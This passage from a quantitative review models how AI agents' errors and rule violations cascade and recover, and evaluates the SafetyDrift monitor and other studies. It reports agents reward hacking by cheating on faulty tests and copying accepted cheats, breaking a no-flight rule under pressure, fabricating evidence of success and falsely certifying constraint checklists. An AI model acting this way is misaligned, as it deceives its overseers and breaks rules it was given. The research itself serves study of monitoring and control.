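The last column doesn't depend on the process being Markov. In any sequence of correct and wrong steps, the number of switches from correct to wrong can differ by at most one from the number of switches back, so the share of wrong steps in a long run has to be close to $q/(q+r)$. The totals from Rahman and colleagues roughly agree with the table. They classified 6,967 mistakes in about 77,000 steps of software and computer-use runs, or 9.1%, and the table implies 9.9% for the same mix of runs. This agreement is a check on the arithmetic and doesn't support the model.

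Reading $\alpha$ as a branching ratio requires strong assumptions: an error affects only the next step, every run has the same probabilities, and the association is causal. Under these assumptions, each error not triggered by an earlier one would start a chain averaging 1.6 errors, including itself, in software and 2.1 in computer use. Preventing errors from triggering others would reduce the share of wrong steps from 4.8% to 3.0% in software and from 11.2% to 5.3% in computer use. These reductions would be smaller if hard tasks explain part of the association.

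Rahman and colleagues also had a language model judge whether each mistake was new or a consequence of an earlier one. It classified 42% of mistakes in the first third of a run as consequences, and 61% of those in the last third. A self-exciting process that starts without errors would produce a rise like this, because at first there are no earlier errors to cause new ones. The long-run share should equal the branching ratio, which is 37% in software and 53% in computer use. The judge's figures are somewhat higher, as they would be if errors had effects beyond the next step. But the classification is fairly subjective, and two judges agreed only moderately well.

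### How long the effect lasts

To estimate the decay $\beta$, we need to know the risk several steps after an error. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAPA*, define a measure that comes close. They study agents that act in simulated homes and in Minecraft, and write $e_t = 1$ if step $t$ is an error and $e_t = 0$ if it isn't. Their error propagation rate at a distance of $k$ steps is

$$\mathrm{EPR}_k = P(e_{t+k}=1 \mid e_t=1) - P(e_{t+k}=1 \mid e_t=0)$$

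This is the excess risk of an error $k$ steps after another error, compared with $k$ steps after a correct step. At $k=1$ it equals the $\alpha$ in the table above.

The way this excess shrinks can help to distinguish the explanations:

- In a two-state chain it is $(1-q-r)^k$. With the software figures it falls from 37.4 percentage points at one step to 5.2 at three steps, and practically to zero at ten.
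- In the per-step self-exciting model it shrinks by a factor of $1-\beta+\alpha$ with each extra step. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ this factor is 0.9. The direct effect of one error shrinks faster, by a factor of 0.8, but the errors it triggers have effects of their own.
- If the errors have no memory and some runs are simply harder than others, it doesn't shrink at all. In the earlier mixture of hard and easy tasks, it stays at 37.6 points at every distance.

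Rahman and colleagues have released step labels for 1,423 runs, so anyone could carry out this test on them.

Zeng and colleagues report an excess of 8.2 percentage points at ten steps for their own agent on household tasks, about 30 points for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5, and more than 45 for Claude 4 Sonnet. In a two-state chain, an excess of 30 points after ten steps requires about 89% of the excess to carry over at each step, so these effects last much longer than the software figures suggest. Differences between tasks could explain part of this, as could the definition of an error, which includes any departure from a reference solution. An agent that takes another route may keep departing from the reference for many steps without making a new mistake.

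Zeng and colleagues also define a rate of decay, but they calculate it from the whole error probability after an error instead of its excess over the ordinary error rate. The whole probability can't fall below the ordinary rate, so the curve flattens and the decay looks slower than it is. If the two-state chain with the software figures were exactly right, the excess would decay at a rate of 0.98 per step, but their formula applied to the first ten steps would give 0.20. The excess is therefore the better basis for estimating $\beta$.

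### Rule violations

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the best evidence on rule-breaking, from 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on problems from *ImpossibleBench*, each with a faulty test that an agent could pass only by cheating. Their instructions were not to cheat, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

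Most of the experiments test how one agent affects another. When a shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. These figures correspond to the off-diagonal entries in the multi-agent matrix of branching ratios.

One experiment comes closer to testing escalation within a single run. Vaid showed agents an accepted cheat as their own earlier attempt, and 72 of 84 (86%) copied it. All 84 copied the same cheat when it appeared under a teammate's name. In another experiment with the same model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 44% cheated with no accepted cheat in the record. If that is a fair comparison, one earlier cheat raised the chance of cheating on the next submission by about 42 percentage points. A submission can involve up to 20 tool calls, so this increase isn't comparable with an $\alpha$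 per step.

These agents reasoned before they acted, so thinking doesn't protect against this effect as it did against arithmetic errors. One likely reason is that an earlier cheat shows the agent a method that works, whereas repeating a wrong sum never helped the models in the arithmetic task. Vaid also found that agents copied inserted cheats in 48 of 84 cases when other agents had written them, but in only 11 of 84 when the experimenters had. An experimenter who inserts an artificial-looking violation may therefore underestimate $\alpha$ considerably.

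The size of the jump also depends on what happens after the violation. In these experiments, rejecting the cheat reduced excitation but didn't eliminate it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included an extra line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance of the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated.

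Additional cheats in the record had much less effect than the first. Among agents using GPT-4.1, 9% cheated with no accepted cheat in view, 86% with one and 94% with three. The first cheat multiplied the odds of cheating by 62, and the next two together by 2.6. The linear and logistic self-exciting models both give each recent violation the same weight, so neither fits this pattern well. A Markov chain in which the first accepted cheat moves the agent into a new state fits better. But these were teammates' cheats, and an agent may respond differently to several of its own.

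To test how long the effect lasts, Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record was also empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 168 agents in each group. This suggests that the effect persists mostly through the transcript, and that starting a new conversation between tasks would remove most of the excitation. The effect did not carry over in Vaid's large networks, where the record never labelled a cheat as accepted and all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

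Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. A model with a true cheating rate of 3.5% would have a 5% chance of never cheating in 84 attempts, so the experiment puts a low upper bound on the effect for this model but doesn't prove that it is zero.

*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested 17 models on 100 written scenarios. Each scenario lists three harmful actions already taken and offers two safe and two harmful ways to continue. In one scenario, somebody has joined a chat to get a leaked exam, paid for it and used it to study. The model's options include reporting this to the instructor and sharing answers with friends.

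With neutral instructions, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never chose a harmful action. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so in 76% of scenarios, but in 47% when the options appeared in other orders. The study didn't test a harmless history under the same neutral instructions, so it isn't clear how much of Gemini's rate was due to the earlier actions.

An added sentence telling the models to stay consistent with the earlier strategy raised the rate of unsafe choices to between 91% and 98% for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. Two smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, had also chosen only safe actions under neutral instructions, but their rates rose only to 14% and 22%. With the same sentence and a completely safe history, no model exceeded 8%. Because the sentence practically orders the model to continue, these results partly measure obedience to that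 instruction.

The same experiment also varied the number of harmful actions. With the extra sentence, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went from 4% to 100% after one harmful action, while GPT-5.5 stayed at or below 3% after one and rose to 76% after two. A jump size or link function fitted to one model may therefore be badly wrong for another. Rodríguez Salgado also turned off the models' reasoning where possible, which may have made the history more influential than it would be in normal use.

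### Risk that rises without an earlier violation

Several studies describe a rising risk of violations that an analyst could easily mistake for self-excitation. In *Agentic Pressure* (2026), an agent must get a user to Tokyo by nine in the morning without booking a flight. It learns that the fastest train would arrive five hours late, tries some alternatives and then books a flight as an "exception". The pressure builds while the agent is still following the rule. Any further violations under the same pressure would cluster without causing one another.

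*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports a rising violation rate among agents that move files, some of which are locked. No agent in the main conditions broke the rule before the first announcement that a file's lock had changed. After that, agents that acted without reasoning broke it increasingly often, while the rate stayed low among agents that reasoned first. Each violation might have made the next more likely, but the growing number of changes to keep track of could also explain the increase. In a model with a constant baseline $\mu$, all of the increase would appear as excitation.

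*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) finds that a correct decision on one item can make an agent more likely to break a policy on a similar-looking item later in the session. For example, an agent that rightly approved one request might wrongly approve the next because it looks similar. As in self-excitation, the transcript influences the agent, but the event that raises the risk is a correct decision rather than a violation, so a Hawkes model would need a second type of event to represent it.

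*State-Induced Risk Amplification of AI Agents*, a 2025 workshop paper, is closer to the Markov view. It hypothesizes that an agent's actions can move the system it works on into a risky state, where the agent is more likely to take further risky actions. The paper describes this with a Markov decision process, a Markov chain whose transitions depend on the agent's choices, and reports the effect in an experiment inspired by traffic monitoring. If escalation works this way, a monitor needs to track the state of the system as well as past violations.

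### Hawkes models fitted to agent logs

In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) fitted Hawkes-type models to real agent logs, but the events were errors and technical failures, not rule violations. They used held-out data to compare each model with an otherwise identical version that left out the effect of earlier incidents.

The first dataset consists of coding sessions from five software repositories. Including the history improved the log-likelihood of incident times by 10.0 (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6) on 78 held-out sessions. Those sessions contained only 52 incidents, so the gain is about 0.19 per incident, which means the history model assigned each incident about 1.2 times as much likelihood on average.

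The second dataset comes from ODCV-Bench, in which agents carry out tasks with conflicting goals and constraints. Of 9,017 decisions, 270 (3.0%) were execution or protocol failures. Adding the history improved the log-likelihood by 4.2 per 1,000 decisions, or about 0.14 per failure. The predictions with and without the history both accounted for the model, the scenario and the prompt, so simple differences in difficulty between scenarios can't explain this gain, although a difficult stretch within a run still could.

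The gains are modest, and Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They had tried different specifications before choosing the larger test set for the coding sessions, and their intervals don't account for this. The versions they used for prediction let an earlier incident either raise or lower the risk, so better predictions show that the history contains information, but not that $\alpha$ is positive.

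Nobody seems to have published a Hawkes model of one agent's rule violations; *HawkesLLM* models only the timing of agents' activity. Fitting a model of violations would require runs that continue after the first violation and logs that give the step number of every violation. Ideally, researchers would also insert a violation into some runs at random, to check whether the fitted $\alpha$ matches the increase in the violation rate that the inserted violation causes.

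## How the recovery probability changes predictions for long runs

A forecast for a long run depends as much on how deviations end as on how one leads to another, though most of the evidence so far concerns the latter. In the three-state chain, each deviation ends in either recovery or irreversible failure, and the recovery probability $r$ largely determines which.

### Varying the recovery probability

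Only the recovery probability $r$ varies in the table. The entry probability $q$ is fixed at 0.03 and the failure probability $b$ at 0.05. The share of deviations that end in failure is $f = b/(r+b)$.

| $r$ | Deviations that end in failure | Mean time to failure | No failure by step 100 | No failure by step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 53 steps | 11% | about 0 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 120 steps | 44% | 0.02% |
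| 0.25 | 17% | 220 steps | 64% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 387 steps | 77% | 7.5% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 653 steps | 86% | 22% |

In the comparison Wang and colleagues published, survival at 100 steps rises from about 0.1 with $r = 0$ to about 0.6 with $r = 0.25$.

As shown earlier, recovery can postpone failure but not prevent it as long as $b$ is above zero. When $b$ is 0.05, $r$ can be at most 0.95 because $r + b$ cannot exceed 1, and even at that maximum only 23% of runs survive 1,000 steps.

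The mean time to failure grows linearly in $r$, by 66.7 steps for each extra 0.1. To see why, count the stretches. A run goes through $1/f$ compliant stretches on average before it fails, each lasting $1/q$ steps, and spends $1/b$ steps deviant in total:

$$\text{mean time to failure} = \frac{1}{qf} + \frac{1}{b}$$

With $r = 0.25$, six compliant stretches of 33.3 steps and 20 deviant steps add up to 220.

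Survival to a fixed step grows nonlinearly with the recovery probability $r$, and the length of the run determines which increases in $r$ help most. In a run of 100 steps, raising $r$ from 0 to 0.25 adds 53 percentage points of survival, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds only 8. In a run of 1,000 steps, the same increases add 1 point and 14 points, respectively. A developer who tests recovery only on short runs could therefore conclude that $r = 0.5$ is good enough, even though most of the benefit for long runs comes from higher values.

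Fast recovery also makes the failure curve look like the constant-hazard baseline. With $r = 0.9$, the hazard is zero at step 1, reaches 0.15% at step 2 and stays there, because the share of deviant runs settles almost immediately. Short tests therefore predict long runs better. With $r = 0.5$, extrapolating from the first ten steps under a constant hazard gives a 19% failure risk by step 100, compared with a true risk of 23%. Without recovery, the same method predicted 43% when the true risk was 89%.

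### Doubling recovery or halving the other probabilities

The two curves in Wang and colleagues' illustration differ only in $r$. Their conclusion that long-run survival in this model depends mainly on $r$ describes those curves fairly, but it is misleading as advice about what to improve. The next table compares three changes for an agent that recovers slowly and one that recovers fast.

| Change | Slow recovery ($r = 0.02$): mean time | No failure by step 100 | Fast recovery ($r = 0.4$): mean time | No failure by step 100 |
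|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 steps | 20% | 320 steps | 73% |
| Double $r$ | 80 steps | 28% | 587 steps | 84% |
| Halve $b$ | 100 steps | 37% | 607 steps | 85% |
| Halve $q$ | 113 steps | 42% | 620 steps | 85% |

Halving $q$ always gives a mean time exactly $1/q$ steps longer than doubling $r$ does, which is 33.3 steps here. Halving $b$ gives a mean time $1/b$ steps longer than doubling $r$ does, which is 20 steps here. Neither difference depends on $r$, so both are large relative to a mean time of 67 steps but small relative to one of 320.

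For an agent that recovers slowly, preventing deviations or making them less destructive helps more than improving recovery by the same proportion. But equal proportional changes may not be equally easy to make. A script that checks the test file after every edit might be enough to raise $r$ tenfold, from $0.02$ to $0.2$, while a tenfold cut in $q$ could be much harder.

### Recovery that is incomplete, late or weakening

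The chain assumes that recovery restores the agent completely and is equally likely at every deviant step. The next table shows the effect of relaxing these assumptions one at a time, starting from $r = 0.3$.

| Kind of recovery | Deviations that end in failure | Mean time to failure |
|---|---|---|
| Full and constant, $r = 0.3$ | 14% | 253 steps |
| The same, but relapse is three times as likely | 14% | 120 steps |
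| None for 10 steps, then $r = 0.3$ | 49% | 88 steps |
| Starts at $r = 0.3$ and shrinks by a fifth each step | 29% | 135 steps |
| None | 100% | 53 steps |

Suppose an agent that has recovered deviates again with probability 0.09 per step instead of 0.03. Modeling this requires the separate "recovered" state mentioned earlier. The agent still recovers six times on average before the run fails, but each compliant stretch after the first lasts 11.1 steps instead of 33.3, so recovery adds only a third as much time to the run.

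An agent may relapse if the cause of its deviation outlasts the repair. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a poisoned document that is still in the agent's mailbox. If a supervisor rolls the agent back to an earlier point, it will read the document again. The paper suggests carrying a record of the incident into the new attempt. It also points out that an agent can return to the task by accident, for instance because a harmful goal and the real one need the same call, and then drift off again. A log that marks every correct step as a recovery would count this accidental return as one.

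If the agent doesn't notice a deviation for ten steps, the chance of avoiding irreversible failure during those steps is $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$. The other 40% of deviations end in irreversible failure before repair begins. Raising the recovery probability $r$ from 0.3 to 0.9 after the delay lengthens the mean time to failure only from 88 to 97 steps, while removing the delay and keeping $r$ at 0.3 lengthens it to 253.

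**Weakening.** Recovery could become less likely the longer the agent stays deviant, perhaps because later work builds on the mistake. If $r$ starts at 0.3 and shrinks by a fifth at every step, the chance that a deviant episode never ends, even with $b = 0$, is

$$(1-0.3)(1-0.24)(1-0.192)\cdots \approx 0.19$$

With constant recovery and no irreversible failure, a run with $q = 0.03$ and $r = 0.3$ would be deviant 9% of the time over the long term. With weakening recovery, it eventually becomes deviant for good, so the deviant state is absorbing in practice even without an irreversible failure. About one deviation in five is permanent, so the average run enters its permanent deviation after roughly 190 steps.

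Whether every episode eventually ends depends on how quickly the recovery probability falls. If the probabilities for all future steps have a finite sum, as they do here ($0.3/0.2 = 1.5$), some episodes never end. If the probability instead falls as 0.3 divided by the number of steps (0.3, 0.15, 0.1, 0.075 and so on), the sum is infinite and every episode ends, but the average length is infinite.

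### Noticing a deviation

For a real agent to recover, it or its supervisor has to notice the deviation, stop it and undo its effects. Each step can fail separately, so a measured "recovery rate" may describe any of them. Nearly all the measurements concern unintentional errors, but an agent that breaks a rule to help it finish a task may be well aware of the violation and still leave it in place.

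Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems under a fixed scheme. The agent at fault or its coordinator flagged a deviation in 17 runs, a tool or verifier in nine, and another agent in three, for a total of 29 (31%). In 68 runs, the transcript contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of these runs. In another 19 of these runs, an agent mentioned the evidence but carried on.

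Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how often agents notice their errors in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*. They collected 619 failed runs in which six agents operated a simulated desktop computer, replayed each run up to its decisive error or some steps past it, and let the same agent continue. Without a hint, the agents recognised that something was wrong in 19.8% to 37.7% of attempts, depending on the model. GPT 5.5 had the highest rate. It also succeeded on 85% of the tasks from a clean start, compared with 5% for the weakest model, so a very large gain in ability came with only a modest gain in noticing errors.

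When agents did notice a deviation, they took 9.3 to 42.1 steps on average. With $b = 0.05$ and a fixed delay, 38% of deviations would end in irreversible failure before the agent noticed at the shorter average, and 88% at the longer. These percentages would be somewhat lower if delays varied around the same average. But the averages exclude attempts in which the agent never noticed.

Asking a model to check its own work may not help much. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) had models develop research proposals under fixed constraints, such as a budget, while a simulated user pushed for more novelty. The models had to end with a checklist of the constraints. Another language model, acting as judge, considered 229 of the constraints in these checklists stretched or broken. The models marked 223 of them as satisfied and flagged none.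 The judge could have been wrong about some, but the checklists would not have warned a user about any of them.

### Stopping and undoing

A deviation can continue after a warning. In the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, agents responded to a problem in 34 cases, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses removed the deviation completely, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem, so the same loop returned in another form.

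Kruthof calls a deviation that persists after a corrective intervention "lock-in", and tested for it by making models review the original constraints twice during the dialogue. The share of runs in which a model departed from a constraint despite being able to restate the constraints correctly fell from 55% to 36% for Qwen3-235B and from 99% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 93% to 92% for Llama-3.3-70B. Forgetting can't explain the remaining departures, because the models restated the constraints almost perfectly on request. The simulated user kept up the pressure after each reminder, so the cause of the deviation was still present. The percentages shouldn't be read as values of $r$ for agents, because the conversations lasted six turns and the main judge scored most departures as minor.

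Coding agents often continue long after a run is lost. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 runs by seven models from 2025 on command-line tasks. Only 18% of failed runs ended soon after the point past which they showed no further recovery. In 24%, the agent spent most of its steps after that point repairing the wrong problem. In 26%, the agent fabricated evidence of success, usually starting at about the same point. A monitor that accepts an agent's own report of a successful repair would therefore count some lost runs as recoveries.

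Undoing is harder still if the agent has changed anything outside its own transcript. El Hamraoui and colleagues separate deviations that only read information from those that also write, for example by sending money or deleting a message. Rolling back the conversation can be enough for the first kind but leaves the effects of the second in place. They define a write as irreversible if the agent cannot restore the earlier state with the operations and information it has at recovery time. By this definition, a reversible action can become irreversible while the agent waits, for example if a scheduled job overwrites the last backup of a deleted file. The failure probability $b$ would then rise during the deviation instead of staying constant.

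A rollback can fail even when nothing outside the agent has changed. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

Hu and colleagues reran every attempt with hints to find out which part of recovery is the main obstacle. Telling the agent only that an earlier error existed achieved about a third of the recoveries that hints could achieve. Telling it the step, the application and the type of error raised recovery by up to 20.3 percentage points over no hint, so finding the error was a bigger obstacle than suspecting one. Even the strongest models failed in more than half of their attempts when told exactly where the error was.

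### Does recovery weaken with time?

In the chain with constant $r$ and $b$, the chance of eventually recovering does not depend on how long the run has been deviant. Several measurements contradict this.

Hu and colleagues let agents take over at different numbers of steps after an error. Claude Opus 4.8 completed the task in 29% of attempts when it took over immediately, 22% when it took over after ten more steps, and 18% after twenty. After 25 steps, none of the six models recovered in any attempt. A plausible cause is that the screenshot of the error was by then no longer among the 20 most recent ones, which were all the agents could see. But the percentages for Claude imply that its zero comes from only seven attempts. If its true rate had stayed at 18%, it would still have had a 25% chance of no success in seven. The later takeovers also come from a different mix of tasks, since they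 require runs that continued for 25 steps after an error. The decline up to step 20 is slower than in the invented example, where the chance of ever recovering (with $b = 0$) drops from 81% to 15% within ten steps.

In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) tested five models on business workflows of increasing size. When an agent's work on a goal failed a check, they recorded whether the work passed one of the next few checks of the same goal.

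| Size of workflow | Recovered within 3 checks | Within 7 checks | Predicted for 7 checks by a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 tokens | 84.4% | 87.9% | 98.7% |
| 1 million tokens | 69.6% | 73.0% | 93.8% |

Workflow size is the amount of text a reference solution exchanges with its tools. The last column extrapolates from the first three checks, assuming a constant recovery probability. For the smaller workflows, a probability of 46% per check gives 84.4% after three checks and 98.7% after seven. Both measured figures after seven checks fall far short of the predictions, because the last four checks added only about 3.5 percentage points. Recovery may weaken with each failed attempt, or some goals may have been nearly impossible from the start. Agents that gave up before making seven attempts would have the same effect. Recovery was also lower in the larger workflows, so an $r$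 measured on short tasks may be too high for long ones.

The coding runs also suggest that recovery becomes less likely the longer an agent stays deviant. In Zhao and colleagues' data, successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones 12. If the recovery probability were constant, deviant stretches ending in recovery and in failure would have the same average length. But the same ambiguity applies here, because the gap could arise without any fall in the recovery probability if agents fix easy errors at once and never fix hard ones, or if failed attempts continue until the agent gives up.

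Annotators judged that 39% of decisive errors in the failed runs left no steps in which recovery was still possible. If each later step had the same 39% chance of making recovery impossible, 23% of errors would have left three or more such steps, and 0.4% would have left more than ten. The actual figures were 44% and 20%. Some errors evidently make recovery impossible immediately, while others stay repairable for a long time, so a single value of $b$ does not describe either group.

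"No recovery seen" is a judgment in hindsight, since the agent might have recovered if it had continued differently. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of success by experiment. They rebuilt the state of the computer at intermediate steps of 47 failed coding-agent runs and let the agent continue from those steps, an average of 331 times per run. They defined the point of no return as the first step after which they could be 95% confident that the chance of success was below 15%. It came a median of 6 steps after the step with the largest drop in the chance of success. The chance of success fell over several steps in 30 runs and mostly at once in the other 17. It clearly went back up in only two runs. Part of the late decline reflects a limit of 100 steps per run, which left the agent fewer steps for repairs.

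Before the point of no return, restarting can work better than waiting for the agent to recover. Shen and colleagues used measured chances of success to choose restart points, then ran the agent again from those points. It succeeded in 39% of 240 new runs, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued. But restarting at the step where a language-model judge marked the first mistake would have lowered the success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points. The judges often marked the wrong step, and the two newest ones reported mistakes in eight out of ten successful runs, so a supervisor relying on them would have thrown those runs away. Intervening more often to raise $r$ can therefore discard runs that would have succeeded, an effect the three-state chain leaves out.

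### What failed runs leave out

A sample of failed runs makes recovery look rarer than it is. In the chain with $r = 0.25$, a run that continues until it fails recovers five times on average before the deviation that ends it. Someone who records only that last deviation would estimate $r$ at zero.

This applies to Wang and colleagues' finding that no response removed the deviation. For each failed run, the annotator recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure, which excluded any fault the agents had completely repaired, so the finding is nearly true by definition. The agents did repair some errors in these runs. In 11 cases, the recorded fault came later than the step that human annotators had marked as decisive, and in most of these the agents had made a real error at the earlier step and then fixed it.

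Zhao and colleagues also examined successful runs and found that the agent had recovered from at least one error in 71% of them (about 433 of 610). If each of the 1,184 failed runs also contained an error, 27% of all runs with an error ended in success. Counting only failed runs would have put this figure at zero. Visible signs of error appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one such sign in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones.

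*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) avoided this selection by having a language model judge every run of Qwen3-8B, a small model, on two tool-use benchmarks. Overall, the agent later corrected 18.7% of its wrong steps. It corrected every error in 14.2% of the runs that had errors, but in only 3.4% of such runs on the benchmark with simulated customers. A training method designed to teach recovery raised both overall rates by less than three percentage points compared with ordinary reinforcement learning.

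The recovery probability $r$ applies to each step, so estimating it from the share of errors that an agent eventually corrects requires knowing how many steps the agent had left after each error. If it had 20 steps left each time, and no irreversible failure occurred during them, correcting 18.7% of errors corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.01. In the chain with $q = 0.03$ and $b = 0.05$, an agent with this $r$ would last 60 steps on average before an irreversible failure, compared with 53 for one that never recovers.

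## Markov chains fitted to agent logs

The chains described so far use invented probabilities or ones derived from summary statistics. SafetyDrift, ProbGuard and TraceToChain estimate a whole transition matrix from logs of agent runs and use it to forecast what happens next. SafetyDrift most resembles the ladder of severity described earlier, and its claims are the boldest of the three.

### SafetyDrift's states

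Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, ran Claude Sonnet several times on each of 40 simulated office and technical tasks, which gave 357 traces with 2,947 steps. They describe the situation after each step by three things:

- data exposure, the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far, on a five-level scale from none to credentials
- tool power, the most powerful kind of action it has taken so far: reading, writing files, running code or using the network
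- reversibility, meaning whether anyone can undo its actions fully, partly or not at all

These make $5 \times 4 \times 3 = 60$ combinations. Twelve rules, applied in order, sort them into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated.

Suppose an agent has to summarise customer feedback and email the summary to the team. Once it reads customer emails that contain personal details, it has accessed sensitive data, and the run is at the mild level. Saving the data to a working file doesn't change the level. No single step looks alarming, but the run counts as violated under the rules once the agent sends the email, because that is an irreversible network action by an agent that has accessed sensitive data.

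"Violated" means something different here from "violation" as used so far, because the twelve rules are the researchers' own and the agent may never have received them. A sent email can't be unsent, so the "violated" state is absorbing and resembles irreversible failure.

Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated the matrix from 2,375 transitions in 285 training traces:

| Current level | Next: safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
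|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 0 | 74% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
| Elevated | 0 | 0 | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 93% | 7% |
| Violated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The 95% interval for the probability of moving from mild to violated is 11% to 16%, and for moving from critical to violated it is 5% to 10%. Both intervals are calculated as if every transition were independent, but the transitions come from repeated runs of the same 40 tasks, so the real uncertainty is larger.

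### Risk within five steps

A run at the critical level has a $0.93^5 = 69.6\%$ chance of avoiding a violation for five steps, so its five-step risk is about 30%. The published figure, calculated from unrounded probabilities, is 29.5%. Under the chain, a run at the mild level has a higher five-step risk, 46.3%.

This happens mainly because the matrix pools different types of task. Mild states are especially common in communication tasks, which all ended in violation, while critical states occur in every type. Dhodapkar and Pishori report that higher levels do carry higher risk in the separate chains they fitted to each type. The twelve rules probably contribute too. A mild run that has accessed sensitive data can reach violation by sending one email, whereas a run can become critical by accessing credentials and running code in a task that gives the agent no reason to send anything.

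| Task type | Traces | Traces with a violation | Risk within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100% | 85.1% from mild, 96.9% from elevated |
| Data handling | 100 | 80% | 56% to 67% from any state |
| System administration | 90 | 4% | under 5% from any state |
| Code debugging | 67 | 3% | under 5% from any state |

Dhodapkar and Pishori call a state a "point of no return" if its five-step risk exceeds 85%. The name is misleading because no run in this chain can return from any level. Shen and colleagues instead located their points of no return by experiment.

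### Does every agent eventually violate safety?

The paper's boldest claim is that every agent will eventually violate safety if nobody supervises it. In the fitted chain, the probability of an eventual violation is 1 from every level. But as shown earlier, any chain that runs forever will reach an absorbing state with probability 1 if every state can lead to one. A state from which the agent can only get worse makes the violation come sooner.

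The data contain no runs long enough to support the claim. The longest trace had 25 steps and the average was about eight. Almost half of the traces, 171 of 357, ended without a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori warn that the result applies only to agents that operate indefinitely, and they base their monitor on the five-step risk.

Pooling makes long forecasts worse. Under the matrix above, a run that starts safe takes about 14 steps on average to reach a violation, and 99.9% of runs have one by step 100. But in system administration and debugging, only six of 157 traces contained a violation. If those traces also averaged about eight steps, the rate was roughly 0.46% per step, and the risk of a violation by step 100 is 37%. Six violations are too few for a precise estimate, so even assuming a constant hazard, the 95% range is about 16% to 63%.

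The chain also has no state for finishing the task. Suppose we add one and give every run that has not yet reached a violation a 12% chance of finishing at each step, so that a run without violations lasts about eight steps on average. With the other probabilities scaled down to match, the chance of ever reaching a violation falls from 100% to 32%. This is only a rough illustration, since real runs don't finish at a constant rate and 52% of the actual traces contained a violation. But it shows that the 100% depends on leaving out the most common way for a run to end safely.

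### What the monitor adds to the task type

The SafetyDrift monitor looks up the risk of a violation within the next five steps for the current level and task type, and warns if that risk exceeds a threshold. Dhodapkar and Pishori tested the monitor on 72 traces, 38 of which contained a violation.

| Method | Violations detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% (36 of 38) | 11.8% (4 of 34) |
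| Language model judging each action alone | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Language model that also sees recent actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Keyword rules | 44.7% | 55.9% |

Because there are so few traces, the 95% intervals for SafetyDrift are wide, at 83% to 99% for the detection rate and 5% to 27% for the false alarm rate. On average, its warnings came 3.7 steps before the violation.

SafetyDrift's results are no better than we would expect from a much simpler rule, which flags every communication and data-handling run at the first step and never flags a technical one. Over all 357 traces, this rule would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) and falsely flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7%). The test set is a fifth of the data, with the same mix of task types and violations, so the rule should catch about 36 of the 38 violations there and raise about four false alarms, the same numbers as SafetyDrift.

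The detection results give no evidence that tracking an agent's risk level works better than knowing its task type. The monitor may still be more useful in practice, because it can let the harmless first part of a task go ahead and warn later. The data were also split by trace, not by task, so most test runs probably repeat a task from the training set. A better test would hold out whole tasks and compare the monitor with the simple rule within one task type, preferably data handling, where only some runs end safely.

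Knowing more of the past helps to predict the next risk level. A chi-squared test rejects the first-order Markov property ($p < 0.001$), and accuracy rises from 75.3% with the current level alone to 81.6% with the previous one added and 83.6% with the two previous ones. But a monitor built on the second-order chain detected the same 94.7% of violations, with the same 11.8% false alarms. The comparison with the simple rule may explain why the monitor did not improve. If the task type almost entirely determines whether the monitor warns, a better model of the steps within a run can change few of its warnings.

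The 75.3% accuracy is only the share of steps at which the level stayed the same. In every row of the pooled matrix, the most likely next level is the current one, so a first-order model that picks the most likely level always predicts no change.

### Labels based on tools

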